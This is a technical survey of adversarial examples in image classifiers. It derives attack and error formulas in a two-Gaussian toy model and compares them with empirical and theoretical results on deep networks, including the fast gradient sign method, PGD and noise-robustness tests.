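# Gaussian toy models of adversarial examples and whether their conclusions hold for deep networks

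## Adversarial perturbations and the two-Gaussian model

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into classes) gets it wrong. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, describe a neural network that correctly labels a picture of a panda, but labels it a wombat after somebody adds noise too faint for a human to see.

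Adversarial perturbations are hard to explain in a real deep network, which has many layers and a very large number of adjustable weights, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of photographs. Much of the theory therefore studies a problem simple enough to solve by hand, in which each of two classes is a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud of points and the boundary between them is flat. Here one can calculate the most damaging perturbation, the share of inputs it causes to be misclassified, and how both depend on the dimension. Whether the results hold for deep networks is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on what "hold" means.

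### Perturbations and budgets

An input is a vector x of d numbers, such as the pixel brightnesses of an image. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, and the classifier receives x′ = x + δ. The perturbation budget ε is the largest allowed size of δ, measured in a chosen norm. The two most common norms are the ℓ2 norm, which is the ordinary length of δ (the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates), and the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single coordinate. In high dimension, the same perturbation can have very different sizes under the two norms. For example, a change of 0.03 to each of 10,000 coordinates has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.03 and an ℓ2 norm of 0.03 × √10,000 = 3.

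A targeted perturbation aims at one particular wrong class (for example, making a classifier label a panda as a wombat), while an untargeted one aims at any wrong class. With two classes there is only one wrong class, so the best targeted and untargeted attacks are the same vector. Shi and Ding (2019) therefore set the distinction aside in a footnote to *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification*, but it matters when there are three or more classes.

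Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under the worst perturbation within the budget. Clean error and robust error are 100% minus the corresponding accuracy. Neither accuracy determines the other. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) point out in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* that a classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly stable but useless.

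### The model and its best classifier

In the two-Gaussian model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input x comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean yμ and covariance Σ. Class +1 is therefore centred at μ and class −1 at −μ. Both classes share the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. A linear classifier with weights w computes the score w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d and predicts the label from the score's sign.

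The Bayes-optimal classifier is the rule with the lowest possible error on unperturbed data. To find it, one asks which class was more likely to produce a given x. The density of class +1 at x is proportional to exp(−½(x−μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x−μ)), and that of class −1 to the same expression with x+μ in place of x−μ. In the logarithm of their ratio the terms xᵀΣ⁻¹x and μᵀΣ⁻¹μ appear once with each sign and cancel. What remains is

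log [p(x | +1) / p(x | −1)] = 2μᵀΣ⁻¹x.

The best guess is +1 exactly when this is positive, so the Bayes-optimal classifier is linear, with w = Σ⁻¹μ. If one class is more common than the other, the rule gains a constant equal to half the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies (*The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, 2021), but the direction of w doesn't change. When the noise is equal and independent in all coordinates, w points in the same direction as μ. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) and many introductory accounts treat this case. With unequal or correlated noise, the two directions differ.

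The clean error follows in two steps. For inputs of class +1 the score is a weighted sum of Gaussian variables and hence itself Gaussian, with mean w·μ and variance wᵀΣw. The classifier errs when the score is negative, that is, when it falls more than w·μ/√(wᵀΣw) standard deviations below its mean. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard Gaussian variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) comes out below t. Φ(0) is one half, Φ(−1) about 16%, Φ(−2) about 2.3% and Φ(−3) about 0.13%. Then

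clean error = Φ(−w·μ / √(wᵀΣw)).

Class −1 has the same error rate by symmetry. For the Bayes-optimal w, both w·μ and wᵀΣw equal μᵀΣ⁻¹μ, so the error rate is Φ(−√(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ)). The quantity under the root measures how far apart the classes are relative to the noise.

### The worst perturbation

The decision boundary is the flat sheet of points where w·x = 0, and w stands perpendicular to it. The shortest way from x to the boundary therefore runs along w. The perturbation

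δ = −(w·x / ‖w‖₂²) w

brings the score to exactly zero, and its length is |w·x|/‖w‖₂. No shorter perturbation can do it, because a perturbation of length L changes the score by at most L‖w‖₂ (this is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). The distance from an input to the boundary is its margin. Fawzi and colleagues take the average of this distance over the data as their measure of a classifier's robustness.

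An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget, by contrast, can move each coordinate by up to ε regardless of the others, so the best attack moves each one by the full ε in the direction that pushes the score toward the wrong class. For an input of class +1, that means δᵢ = −ε·sign(wᵢ). The score drops by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), so small weights contribute as well as large ones.

The dual norm covers both cases. Written ‖w‖*, it is the largest change in the score that a perturbation of size one can produce. If the budget is in the ℓ2 norm, ‖w‖* is the ordinary length of w; if it is in the ℓ∞ norm, ‖w‖* is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. An attacker with budget ε can lower the score by ε‖w‖* and no more, so an input of class +1 survives only if its score exceeds ε‖w‖*. The error formula needs one change:

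robust error = Φ(−(w·μ − ε‖w‖*) / √(wᵀΣw)).

Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, state this result for every linear rule, every covariance and every norm, and credit it to earlier work by Bhagoji and colleagues. Robust error includes inputs the classifier already got wrong as well as those it gets wrong only because of the attack. Subtracting the clean error gives the error the attack adds.

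Shi and Ding derived the ℓ2 version for equal noise and tested it on classifiers trained on samples. They drew 5,000 points in 361 dimensions, trained a linear support vector machine (a standard method that looks for a boundary with a wide margin) on 4,000 of them, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times for each setting. The measured error rates were very close to the formula's values. Because the data were drawn from Gaussians, as the formula assumes, this agreement mainly checks the algebra rather than whether the formula applies to real data.

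### Ten thousand weak coordinates

In an example with d = 10,000 coordinates, each coordinate has mean 0.03 in class +1 and −0.03 in class −1, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The sign of a single coordinate matches the class only 51.2% of the time. But the mean vector μ has length 0.03 × √10,000 = 3, so the Bayes-optimal classifier, which predicts the sign of the coordinates' sum, has a clean error of Φ(−3), or 0.13%.

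If the weights are scaled to 1/100 each, the score of a class +1 input has mean 3 and standard deviation 1. The absolute weights sum to 100, so a perturbation with ℓ∞ norm at most ε can lower the score by up to 100ε.

| ℓ∞ budget | Mean score of class +1 after the attack | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.13% |
| 0.01 | 2 | 2.28% |
| 0.02 | 1 | 15.87% |
| 0.03 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.06 | −3 | 99.87% |

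Changing each coordinate by 0.06, which is 6% of the noise already in that coordinate, takes the classifier from nearly always right to nearly always wrong.

Suppose now that the changes have the same size but random signs. Their contributions to the score mostly cancel, and the sum has a standard deviation of 0.06 × 100/100 = 0.06, so the perturbation is harmless. The worst choice of signs moves the score by 6, a hundred times as far. The two perturbations have the same ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms and differ only in how their signs line up with the weights.

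Every coordinate here is a non-robust feature at a budget of 0.06, because it weakly predicts the class and a perturbation within the budget can reverse the prediction by moving the coordinate's mean from 0.03 to −0.03. The vulnerability depends on the signal being spread across many coordinates. If the whole signal is in one coordinate, with mean 3 there and 0 elsewhere, the clean error is still 0.13%, but the best classifier uses only that coordinate. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 then lowers the score by only 0.06, and the robust error is Φ(−2.94), about 0.16%. Dan and colleagues give the same comparison with a signal of length 6 and a budget of 6/√d. No classifier has a robust error below 50% when the signal is spread evenly, but a nearly perfect robust classifier exists when the signal is in one coordinate. The two problems are equally hard under ℓ2 attacks, since one is a rotation of the other.

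### When the attack changes the class itself

In the last row of the table, subtracting 0.06 from every coordinate of a class +1 input moves its mean from μ to −μ, which makes its distribution exactly that of class −1. The classifier therefore labels these shifted inputs correctly when it assigns them to class −1, and the 99.87% "error" is its clean accuracy on that class. Shi and Ding make the point in general terms. With equal noise, a shift of 2‖μ‖ along the signal turns one class into the other, and no classifier can defend against it.

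The perturbed panda, by contrast, still looks like a panda. So the two-Gaussian model with equal noise, whose optimal ℓ2 attack always runs along μ, seems to describe a different phenomenon from the one that needed explaining. How serious this is depends on the definition of an adversarial example, and the literature has at least three. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sort them in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* by what the prediction on x′ has to differ from. Let h be the classifier and c the true labelling, which in the two-Gaussian model one can take to be the more probable class at each point. The last column below applies the definitions to the Bayes-optimal classifier of the 10,000-coordinate example.

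| Definition | An attack succeeds if | Success rate at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) differs from h(x) | 99.87% |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) differs from the original label of x | 99.87% |
| Error region | h(x′) differs from c(x′) | 0% |

The robust-error formula uses the corrupted-instance definition. All three definitions agree if the classifier labels x correctly and the true label stays the same everywhere within the budget. The second condition is a reasonable assumption for small perturbations of photographs. In the two-Gaussian model, it fails near the boundary at any budget, and for most inputs at a budget of 0.06.

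The choice of definition can also mislead in the other direction. Diochnos and colleagues study rules that answer yes only if every bit on some list equals 1, with random bits as inputs. Suppose the learned rule lists 100 bits and the true rule only 4. By the prediction-change definition, an attacker must flip about 50 bits on average, so the learned rule looks very stable. By the error-region definition, 5 flips always suffice to reach an input on which the learned rule is wrong. Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition as the default. However, *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that perturbed inputs usually come without labels, so experimenters can't measure c(x′). This is a good reason for them to use the original label instead and keep the budget small.

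Petersen and Zech call x′ an adversarial example only if a ground-truth classifier, which stands for human judgement, puts x and x′ in the same class while h classifies x correctly and x′ incorrectly. They show that a Bayes-optimal classifier has no adversarial examples if every relevant point could occur as data. Gaussian distributions have positive density everywhere, so the two-Gaussian model meets this condition, and its optimal classifier has no adversarial examples at any perturbation budget. Photographs do not meet the condition. People can still classify aatural image of a panda after noise is added, but no camera would have taken the resulting image, so a classifier can be perfect on real photographs and still get it wrong. Petersen and Zech give a simple example in which all the data lie on a line segment. A tilted boundary can separate the two halves of the segment without error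 and yet pass so close to every point that a tiny step off the line crosses it.

Another repair keeps the Gaussian model and restricts the attacker. Shi and Ding call x′ a strong-adversarial example if the prediction changes, the whole perturbation has length at most ε, and its component along the signal direction μ/‖μ‖ has size at most δ (here a number, not the perturbation). The attacker can still use the rest of the ε limit in other directions, but can move the input towards the other class by at most δ.

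The paper's illustration is a grey image of 19 × 19 cells in which only the centre cell carries the signal, with ‖μ‖ = 4 and unit noise. A perturbation of length 5.7 in a random direction is hardly visible. An ordinary attack of the same length on a trained support vector machine changes the centre cell so much that a person would also classify the image differently. A strong-adversarial attack with δ = 1.2 barely changes the centre cell but still makes the machine misclassify the image.

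The formula shows why. Let θ be the angle between w and μ. An ordinary attack lowers the score by ε‖w‖. Under the restriction it lowers the score by g‖w‖, where

g = β cos θ + √(ε² − β²) sin θ, with β the smaller of δ and ε cos θ.

For the Bayes-optimal rule, θ is zero and g is only 1.2, so the error is Φ(−2.8), or 0.26%, compared with Φ(1.7), or 95.5%, under the ordinary definition. A rule tilted by about 18 degrees, so that cos θ = 0.95, is much closer to the panda example. Its clean error is still under 0.01%, so nobody would notice the tilt from test accuracy. But g rises to 2.88 and the strong-adversarial error to about 18%, because the attacker can now use nearly the whole budget in directions that carry no information about the class but still affect the classifier's output.

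Shi and Ding conclude that the right goal is strong-adversarial robustness, not ordinary robustness. But defining strong-adversarial robustness requires μ, which the classifier is supposed to learn. In their experiment, keeping only the ten largest weights of the support vector machine brings its strong-adversarial error close to the optimum when the signal is in one coordinate. This fails when the signal is spread evenly over all 361 coordinates, because it relies on the assumption that only a few coordinates of μ matter. For images, nobody can specify the signal direction. Shi and Ding suggest using the direction in which the likelihood ratio of the classes changes fastest at each input, which is sensible but requires the class densities, which are also unknown.

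### What the model assumes

The formulas above rest on six assumptions, and some of them do more work than others.

- There are two classes, which makes targeted and untargeted attacks the same.
- The noise is Gaussian. This gives the exact error rates through Φ, and it also fills the whole space with possible data.
- Both classes share one covariance. Without this the quadratic terms do not cancel and the best boundary is curved.
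- The means are known or easy to learn. Dan and colleagues construct a classifier from n examples whose extra robust error, over the best possible, shrinks in proportion to d/n, so "easy" requires a sample that is large compared with the dimension.
- The classifier is linear, so one perturbation is the worst for every input of a class. Inside the model this costs nothing, because the best robust classifier is also linear.
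- The attacker knows the classifier and faces only a limit on the norm of the perturbation. Rotating a picture or covering part of it falls outside the model.

Linearity is the assumption that deep networks most plainly violate, though perhaps not over short distances. A network is locally linear if its output changes almost in proportion to the perturbation over the distances an attack covers. The calculation for w then applies with the network's gradient in place of w.

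### Four senses of carrying over

The toy model's weakest conclusion, that an accurate classifier can fail under small perturbations, also holds for deep networks. This is poor evidence for the model, because people knew about these failures before they built such models to explain them, and many rival explanations predict them equally well.

The direction of adversarial perturbations is a harder test of the two-Gaussian model than their existence, because a network could easily have adversarial examples in directions that no two-Gaussian model would predict. In the model, the worst perturbation is the same for all inputs of a class, and for the optimal rule with an ℓ2 budget it lies along Σ⁻¹μ. The model also gives a reason why a perturbation made for one network often fools another (attack transfer): two linear classifiers trained on the same Gaussian data end up with similar weights.

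The formula also predicts how the error grows with the budget and the dimension. Deep networks are unlikely to match it exactly, so it is more useful to test whether the order of magnitude is right and whether spreading the signal over more coordinates makes a network more vulnerable to an ℓ∞ attacker, as it does in the example.

The two-Gaussian model's conclusions might also carry over to how deep networks respond to adversarial training. This means training on inputs that the trainer perturbs, at each step, to raise the current model's loss (its measure of error) as much as the budget allows. In the two-Gaussian model, one can work out how this changes w and how much it reduces clean accuracy. Anyone designing a defence needs this sense of carrying over more than the others, and success in the others does not guarantee it. A toy model may correctly predict that the perturbations exist,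 and even where they point, but still be wrong about how a network responds to adversarial training.

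## The linear explanation and the comparison with random noise

The calculations in the two-Gaussian model apply to a deep network only if the network is close to linear over the distance an attack covers. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that deep networks meet this condition, and that they are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers. Until then, the usual guess was that deep networks are extremely nonlinear, with small pockets of wrong answers scattered among the right ones.

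### Many small changes in one sum

The linear explanation starts from the precision of the data. Digital images often store each pixel in 8 bits, which discards differences in brightness smaller than one step of the 8-bit scale. A perturbation that changes every pixel by less than one step should therefore not affect a sensible classifier's output. It can affect a linear classifier's output, because the classifier adds up the changes across pixels. As in the two-Gaussian model, an ℓ∞ attacker with budget ε can change the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. This equals εmd, where d is the number of coordinates and m is the average absolute weight. If ε and m stay fixed, the change in the score grows in proportion to d.

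The less obvious claim was about networks. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive inputs on unchanged and replace negative ones by zero, or maxout units, which output the largest of several linear functions. Engineers chose these units because nearly linear networks are easier to train. If the resulting network is nearly linear in its input too, the gradient of the loss can stand in for w, and a single step should be enough to fool it:

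δ = ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x).

Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method. They tested it on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where a linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the perturbed test images. A maxout network misclassified 89.4%, and its average confidence on the perturbed images was 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15%. The changes allowed on MNIST were large. Pixels in MNIST images are nearly all black or white, so they thought a classifier should tolerate changes within a range of width 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

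They also checked whether the direction of the perturbation mattered. They trained one maxout network on digits with a fixed amount randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and another on digits with a random amount of noise at each pixel. The gradient attack still fooled these networks on 86.2% and 90.4% of images, about as often as it fooled the network trained without noise. Training on gradient-sign perturbations brought the rate down to 17.9%. Random noise is a poor substitute because its expected dot product with any fixed weight vector is zero, as with the random signs in the ten-thousand-coordinate example.

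Results from less linear models gave the linear explanation some further support. A shallow radial basis function network, whose response fades with distance from a stored pattern, misclassified 55.4% of the perturbed digits, but with low confidence. However, such networks generalise poorly, and the deeper variants that resisted the attack could not fit their training data well.

The success of a one-step attack is weaker evidence for linearity than it may seem. The attack works whenever the score for the right class falls far enough, even if it doesn't fall in proportion to the step. The budget on MNIST is so large that the attack could succeed even if the score changed quite nonlinearly along the step. A proper test of linearity has to compare a measured distance or change with the one that linearity predicts.

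### What happens when the signal grows too

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the argument from dimension leaves out the growth of the score itself. The score w·x is also a sum of d terms. If the weights and pixels keep the same distribution as d increases, the score grows as fast as the change an attacker can make to it, and the ratio of the two stays constant.

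They tested this by classifying 3s and 7s from MNIST, first at the original 28 × 28 size and then enlarged to 200 × 200 by interpolation, with a little random noise added to the pixels in both cases. A linear support vector machine had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. Making it misclassify 99% of the test digits took perturbations of ℓ2 length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Dividing by the square root of the number of pixels gives a typical change of 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the attack is just as visible on the large images, even though they have more than fifty times as many pixels.

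The two-Gaussian model shows when dimension matters. The ℓ∞ budget that brings the mean score of class +1 to zero is

ε₀ = w·μ / (|w₁| + … + |w_d|).

When the weights have the same signs as the coordinates of μ, this is a weighted average of the signal per coordinate, and d does not appear in it. Suppose the signal is the same in every coordinate and the noise is independent with standard deviation 1. One can then increase d while fixing either the signal per coordinate or the total signal ‖μ‖.

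| Coordinates d | Clean error, signal 0.03 in each | ε₀ | Clean error, total signal 3 | ε₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38% | 0.03 | 0.13% | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.13% | 0.03 | 0.13% | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 0.03 | 0.13% | 0.003 |

If every new coordinate brings as much signal as the old ones, the classifier becomes more accurate and no easier to attack. If the same total signal is spread over more coordinates, accuracy stays the same but the classifier becomes easier to attack, because the perturbation needed per coordinate shrinks like 1/√d. Tanay and Griffin saw no change when they enlarged images of digits because the added pixels mostly repeat their neighbours, which keeps both the accuracy and the signal per pixel roughly fixed.

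Their second objection was a classification problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The images have 100 × 100 pixels, and the left half is random noise in both classes. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine trained on 5,000 images of each class separates them perfectly, with weights near zero on the left half and equal weights on the right. To reach the decision boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half grey by changing each of its 5,000 pixels by 0.5, a perturbation of ℓ2 length 35. A person would also place the resulting image halfway between the classes. If the attacker continues in the same direction, the image becomes a real member of the other class.

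This classifier is exactly linear and has as many inputs as the ten-thousand-coordinate example, but it is safe because its ε₀ is 0.5, compared with 0.03 in that example. Goodfellow and colleagues claimed in their introduction that linear behaviour in high dimension is sufficient to cause adversarial examples. The half-image problem refutes this, but not their more careful claim that a linear model can have adversarial examples if the dimension is high enough. The linear explanation also needs a reason why the classifier relies on patterns that are weak in every coordinate.

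Tanay and Griffin also doubted that linear classifiers and deep networks fail in the same way. On MNIST, the perturbation that fools a linear classifier is plainly visible and resembles the average image of a 3 minus the average image of a 7. The perturbation that fools GoogLeNet, a deep network trained on ImageNet photographs, is invisible and looks like fine-grained static. They attributed the difference to decision boundaries that tilt until they lie close to the data, which can happen when the data vary little in some direction.

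### From an error rate in noise to a distance

One can test whether a boundary is flat without knowing which way it faces. Take an image x that a classifier labels correctly, with a flat boundary at distance D, and add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every coordinate. Only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can carry the image across. That component is a Gaussian variable with standard deviation σ, however many coordinates there are, so the noisy image crosses with probability p = Φ(−D/σ). Solving for the distance gives

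D = −σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value t at which Φ(t) = p. This is the clean-error formula of the two-Gaussian model read backwards. Class +1 in that model is the point μ plus Gaussian noise, and an error rate of 0.13% puts the boundary three standard deviations from μ.

For an error rate of p = 1%, Φ⁻¹(p) is −2.33, so the boundary lies at a distance of 2.33σ. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) calculates this distance as 0.23 for σ = 0.1 and compares it with the length of the noise, which is about σ√d. In three dimensions the noise has length 0.17, so the nearest error is further away than a typical noisy copy. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so the noise has length 5.54, and a 1% error rate at that distance implies an error 24 times closer.

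Lowering the error rate in noise adds little to the distance to the nearest error. Reducing the rate from 1% to one in a million only about doubles the distance, from 2.33σ to 4.75σ. For the nearest error to be as far away as a typical noisy CIFAR-10 image, the error rate in noise would have to be around 10⁻⁶⁶⁹, which no test could measure. A classifier can therefore seem flawless in noise and still have errors close to every image.

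### The isoperimetric inequality

The formula assumes a flat boundary. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a classical result, holds whether the errors form one block, a thin shell or thousands of scattered pockets, but it applies to the noisy copies of an image rather than the image itself. It shows that, for a given error rate among noisy copies, the typical noisy copy is furthest from an error when the errors fill a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. If 1% of noisy copies are errors, then at least half of all noisy copies lie within 2.33σ of an error, whatever the classifier. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, had already proved a related bound for a simple high-dimensional dataset, relating the error rate to the average distance to the nearest error.

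The original image has no such guarantee. Suppose σ is 0.1, d is 3,072, and a classifier errs exactly when the noise vector is longer than 5.71. It then misclassifies about 1% of noisy copies. A typical noisy copy is 0.17 away from an error, within the limit of 0.23, but the original image is 5.71 away. So the isoperimetric inequality does not imply that a clean photograph has an adversarial example nearby. For clean photographs, the formula for D is a prediction about the shape of the boundary, and it could be false.

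### Testing the prediction on image networks

Ford and colleagues tested the linear explanation on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error, at distance D, with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and brings the perturbation back within the budget after each one. If the boundary is flat, the points should lie on the line D = 2.33σ. They plotted medians for groups of 50 images, and most fell close to the line, both for networks with ordinary training and for networks trained on noisy images. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed from the line the most, with errors further away than predicted.

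Two single images give a sense of how close "close" is.

| | CIFAR-10 image | ImageNet panda |
|---|---|---|
| Noise level σ | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Noisy copies given the target label | 0.21%, "frog" | 0.1%, "miniature poodle" |
| Predicted distance to that label | 0.081 | 0.246 |
| Distance found by the attack | 0.159 | 0.189 |

The first prediction, 0.081, does not match the stated error rate of 0.21%. The formula gives 0.115 for that rate and 0.081 for a rate of 2.1%. Still, the predictions are within a factor of two of the distances found. For the panda, an untargeted attack found a much closer error, the label "indri" (a kind of lemur), at a distance of 0.024. If the boundary at that distance were flat, 38% of the noisy copies would cross it. We therefore can't infer much about the distance to the nearest error of any kind from a good prediction for one wrong label.

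They also tested the isoperimetric bound. For each image they drew 1,000 noisy copies, attacked each copy and took the median distance to an error. For all five networks, this distance was close to the maximum possible under the bound, given the network's error rate in noise. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 increased the distance mainly by lowering that error rate.

These results are strong evidence against scattered pockets of error, because a nearly flat boundary is enough to explain how close the errors are. They do not explain why the networks make errors in noise. They also do not support the Gaussian model of the data, because the only Gaussian distribution in the experiment is the added noise. PGD may miss the nearest error, so the measured distances are upper limits, and the search stopped at a distance of 1.

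Because robustness to noise and robustness to attacks are linked, an easy test in Gaussian noise can help expose defences that don't work. Several published defences had only appeared to work because they hid the gradient from the attacker without moving the decision boundary, and Ford and colleagues found that none of them improved performance in noise. The test is fallible, though, since an adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small perturbations without doing better in noise. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a strongly nonlinear boundary. Gaussian noise is also only one kind of corruption, and adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% on CIFAR-10 images with severely altered contrast.

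### Stable in noise and open to attack

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, approached the same geometry from the other side. They asked how often random noise would reveal that an image is open to attack. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at distance ε, and the noise is uniform in a ball of radius r around the image, with r at least ε. They proved that the noise crosses the boundary with probability at most

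½(1 − ε²/r²)^(d/2).

For 3,072 coordinates and a ball twice as wide as the attack is long, the limit is about 10⁻¹⁹². This is compatible with the results of Ford and colleagues, who found errors in noise and inferred attacks from them, because Ford's group and Sutton's group used noise of very different lengths. On CIFAR-10, noise has to be about 24 times as long as the shortest attack before it causes a 1% error rate, and Sutton and colleagues used noise only up to 10 times as long.

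They trained small convolutional networks, each to separate one pair of classes from CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small grey images of clothing) or GTSRB (German traffic signs). They also used two ready-made ImageNet networks. For every image that an attack could flip, they drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball several times as wide as that attack was long, and counted the image as flipped if any draw changed its label. The table gives their results on test images, with medians over pairs of classes for the first three datasets. The last column gives the share expected if the boundary were flat and exactly as far away as the attack they found.

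| Dataset | Coordinates | Open to attack | Flipped by noise 5 times as long | Flipped by noise 10 times as long | Flat boundary, 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 53.0% | 13.4% | 57.4% | 99% |
| GTSRB | 2,700 | 77.0% | 5.1% | 36.1% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90.0% | 2.6% | 40.6% | 0.003% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | – | 2.5% | practically 0 |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.1% | – | 1.4% | practically 0 |

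The results support the main claim well. Random noise five times as long as the adversarial perturbation leaves most of these images correctly classified even after 2,000 attempts, and a single attempt would almost never change the label. But the prediction that assumes a flat decision boundary is far off, too high in some cases and too low in others.

On CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, noise flips far more images than it would if the boundary were flat and at the measured distance. The most likely reason is that the attack did not find the shortest perturbation. If the true distance were 0.63 times the one found, a flat boundary would produce the observed 41% on CIFAR-10. An error of that size changes the probability that a single draw of noise crosses the boundary by a factor of more than ten thousand. This sensitivity also helps to explain why the flat boundary looked so much better in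 Ford and colleagues' plots, which compared distances rather than probabilities.

On Fashion-MNIST, the boundary probably bends away from the image in many directions, so the region of errors is smaller than a half-space. A poor attack cannot explain the result, because a shorter true distance would only raise the prediction above 99%.

Sutton and colleagues also found that random noise does reveal the vulnerability when the two classes occupy half-balls with their flat faces together and no gap between them. In high dimension, most points of a half-ball lie within a distance of order 1/√d of its face. Noise of a fixed length has a component of the same order towards the face, so it flips the classification of a roughly constant share of points in every dimension. With a gap between the half-balls, that share shrinks exponentially as d grows, so a margin between the classes, though normally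 desirable, hides the vulnerability from random testing.

The groups disagree somewhat on whether training on noisy images improves adversarial robustness. Ford and colleagues measured a moderate gain. On CIFAR-10, Sutton and colleagues found no significant reduction in vulnerability and a large loss of accuracy, even with large perturbations. The 2014 MNIST controls are consistent with Sutton and colleagues' result. Learning to classify noisy images is also hard. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise of σ = 0.15, and it reached 99.9% accuracy on the noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images.

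### What theorems establish for random weights

Mathematicians have proved that, for networks with random weights, one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example. The linear case shows how far away to expect the decision boundary. If w is a random vector in a high dimension d, it is nearly perpendicular to any fixed x, and |w·x| is typically about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d. The distance to the boundary, |w·x|/‖w‖, is therefore about ‖x‖/√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 1/55 of the image's norm.

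Montanari and Wu (2023), in *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations*, extended this to fully connected networks of any width. For an input x of length √d, a single step along the gradient can be much shorter than x and still change the sign of the output with probability tending to 1 as the dimension and the width grow. Earlier proofs required limits on the width because they showed that the network is nearly linear throughout a neighbourhood of x. Montanari and Wu needed near-linearity only along the gradient, the direction the attack uses.

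*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves a similar result for convolutional networks. An earlier proof had shown that adversarial examples exist in random convolutional networks, but it gave a larger distance than necessary and no method for finding them. Daniely and Mehalel reduce the distance to order ‖x‖/√d for typical inputs and show that a single gradient step reaches an adversarial example with probability at least 95%.

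Their proof uses three facts about a random network, each of which holds with high probability. The output at x is at most some constant a in absolute value. The gradient at x has length at least C. Within a distance of 2a/C from x, the gradient changes by at most C/3. If an attacker follows the gradient for that distance, its length stays at least 2C/3, so the output changes by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3. This is more than a, so the sign flips. A slightly more technical version of the argument shows that a single straight step also works. The third fact is local linearity, which they prove rather than assume. The proof requires a fixed number of layers, whose width does not grow too much from one to the next, and smooth activation functions. This excludes ReLUs, though Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar ideas would work for them.

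Random weights describe a network before training, when it classifies no better than chance. Its output is small compared with what its gradient could produce, because the weights are unrelated to the image. Training changes this. In the half-image problem, an image with a white right half has a length of about 82, so the boundary of a random linear rule would typically be about 0.8 away, whereas the trained classifier's boundary is 35 away. The theorems show that the architecture alone does not prevent adversarial examples and that training would have to remove them, but not that training fails to do so.

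Results on trained networks are much narrower. Montanari and Wu mention one showing that two-layer ReLU networks are non-robust if they classify their whole training set correctly and the number of training examples is small, roughly √d, where d is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, but the training set has 50,000 images.

### Where trained boundaries curve

Measurements of trained networks show boundaries that are flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few. The evidence comes from universal perturbations, which are single small vectors that change a network's label for most natural images, unlike ordinary adversarial perturbations, which differ for each image. In the two-Gaussian model, one vector works for a whole class, but it pushes the other class further from the boundary, so with balanced classes it can change the label of at most about half the data.

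In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) asked how far flat decision boundaries could explain universal perturbations. A linear classifier with L classes has a flat boundary between each pair, and the directions perpendicular to these boundaries span only L − 1 dimensions. Small universal perturbations therefore exist, provided one may add the vector to some images and subtract it from others. In a deep network, the perpendicular directions at different images span more dimensions, so the flat model guarantees only universal perturbations much longer than the ones people had found.

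A step can reach a curved boundary even if it has no component towards the nearest point on that boundary. Suppose an image lies at distance 1 from a flat boundary. Moving parallel to the boundary never reaches it. If the boundary instead curves around the image like the inside of a bowl with radius 5, with its nearest point still at distance 1, a sideways step of length 3 reaches it. If the boundaries near many different images curve around them in the same sideways direction, one vector can take all of those images across.

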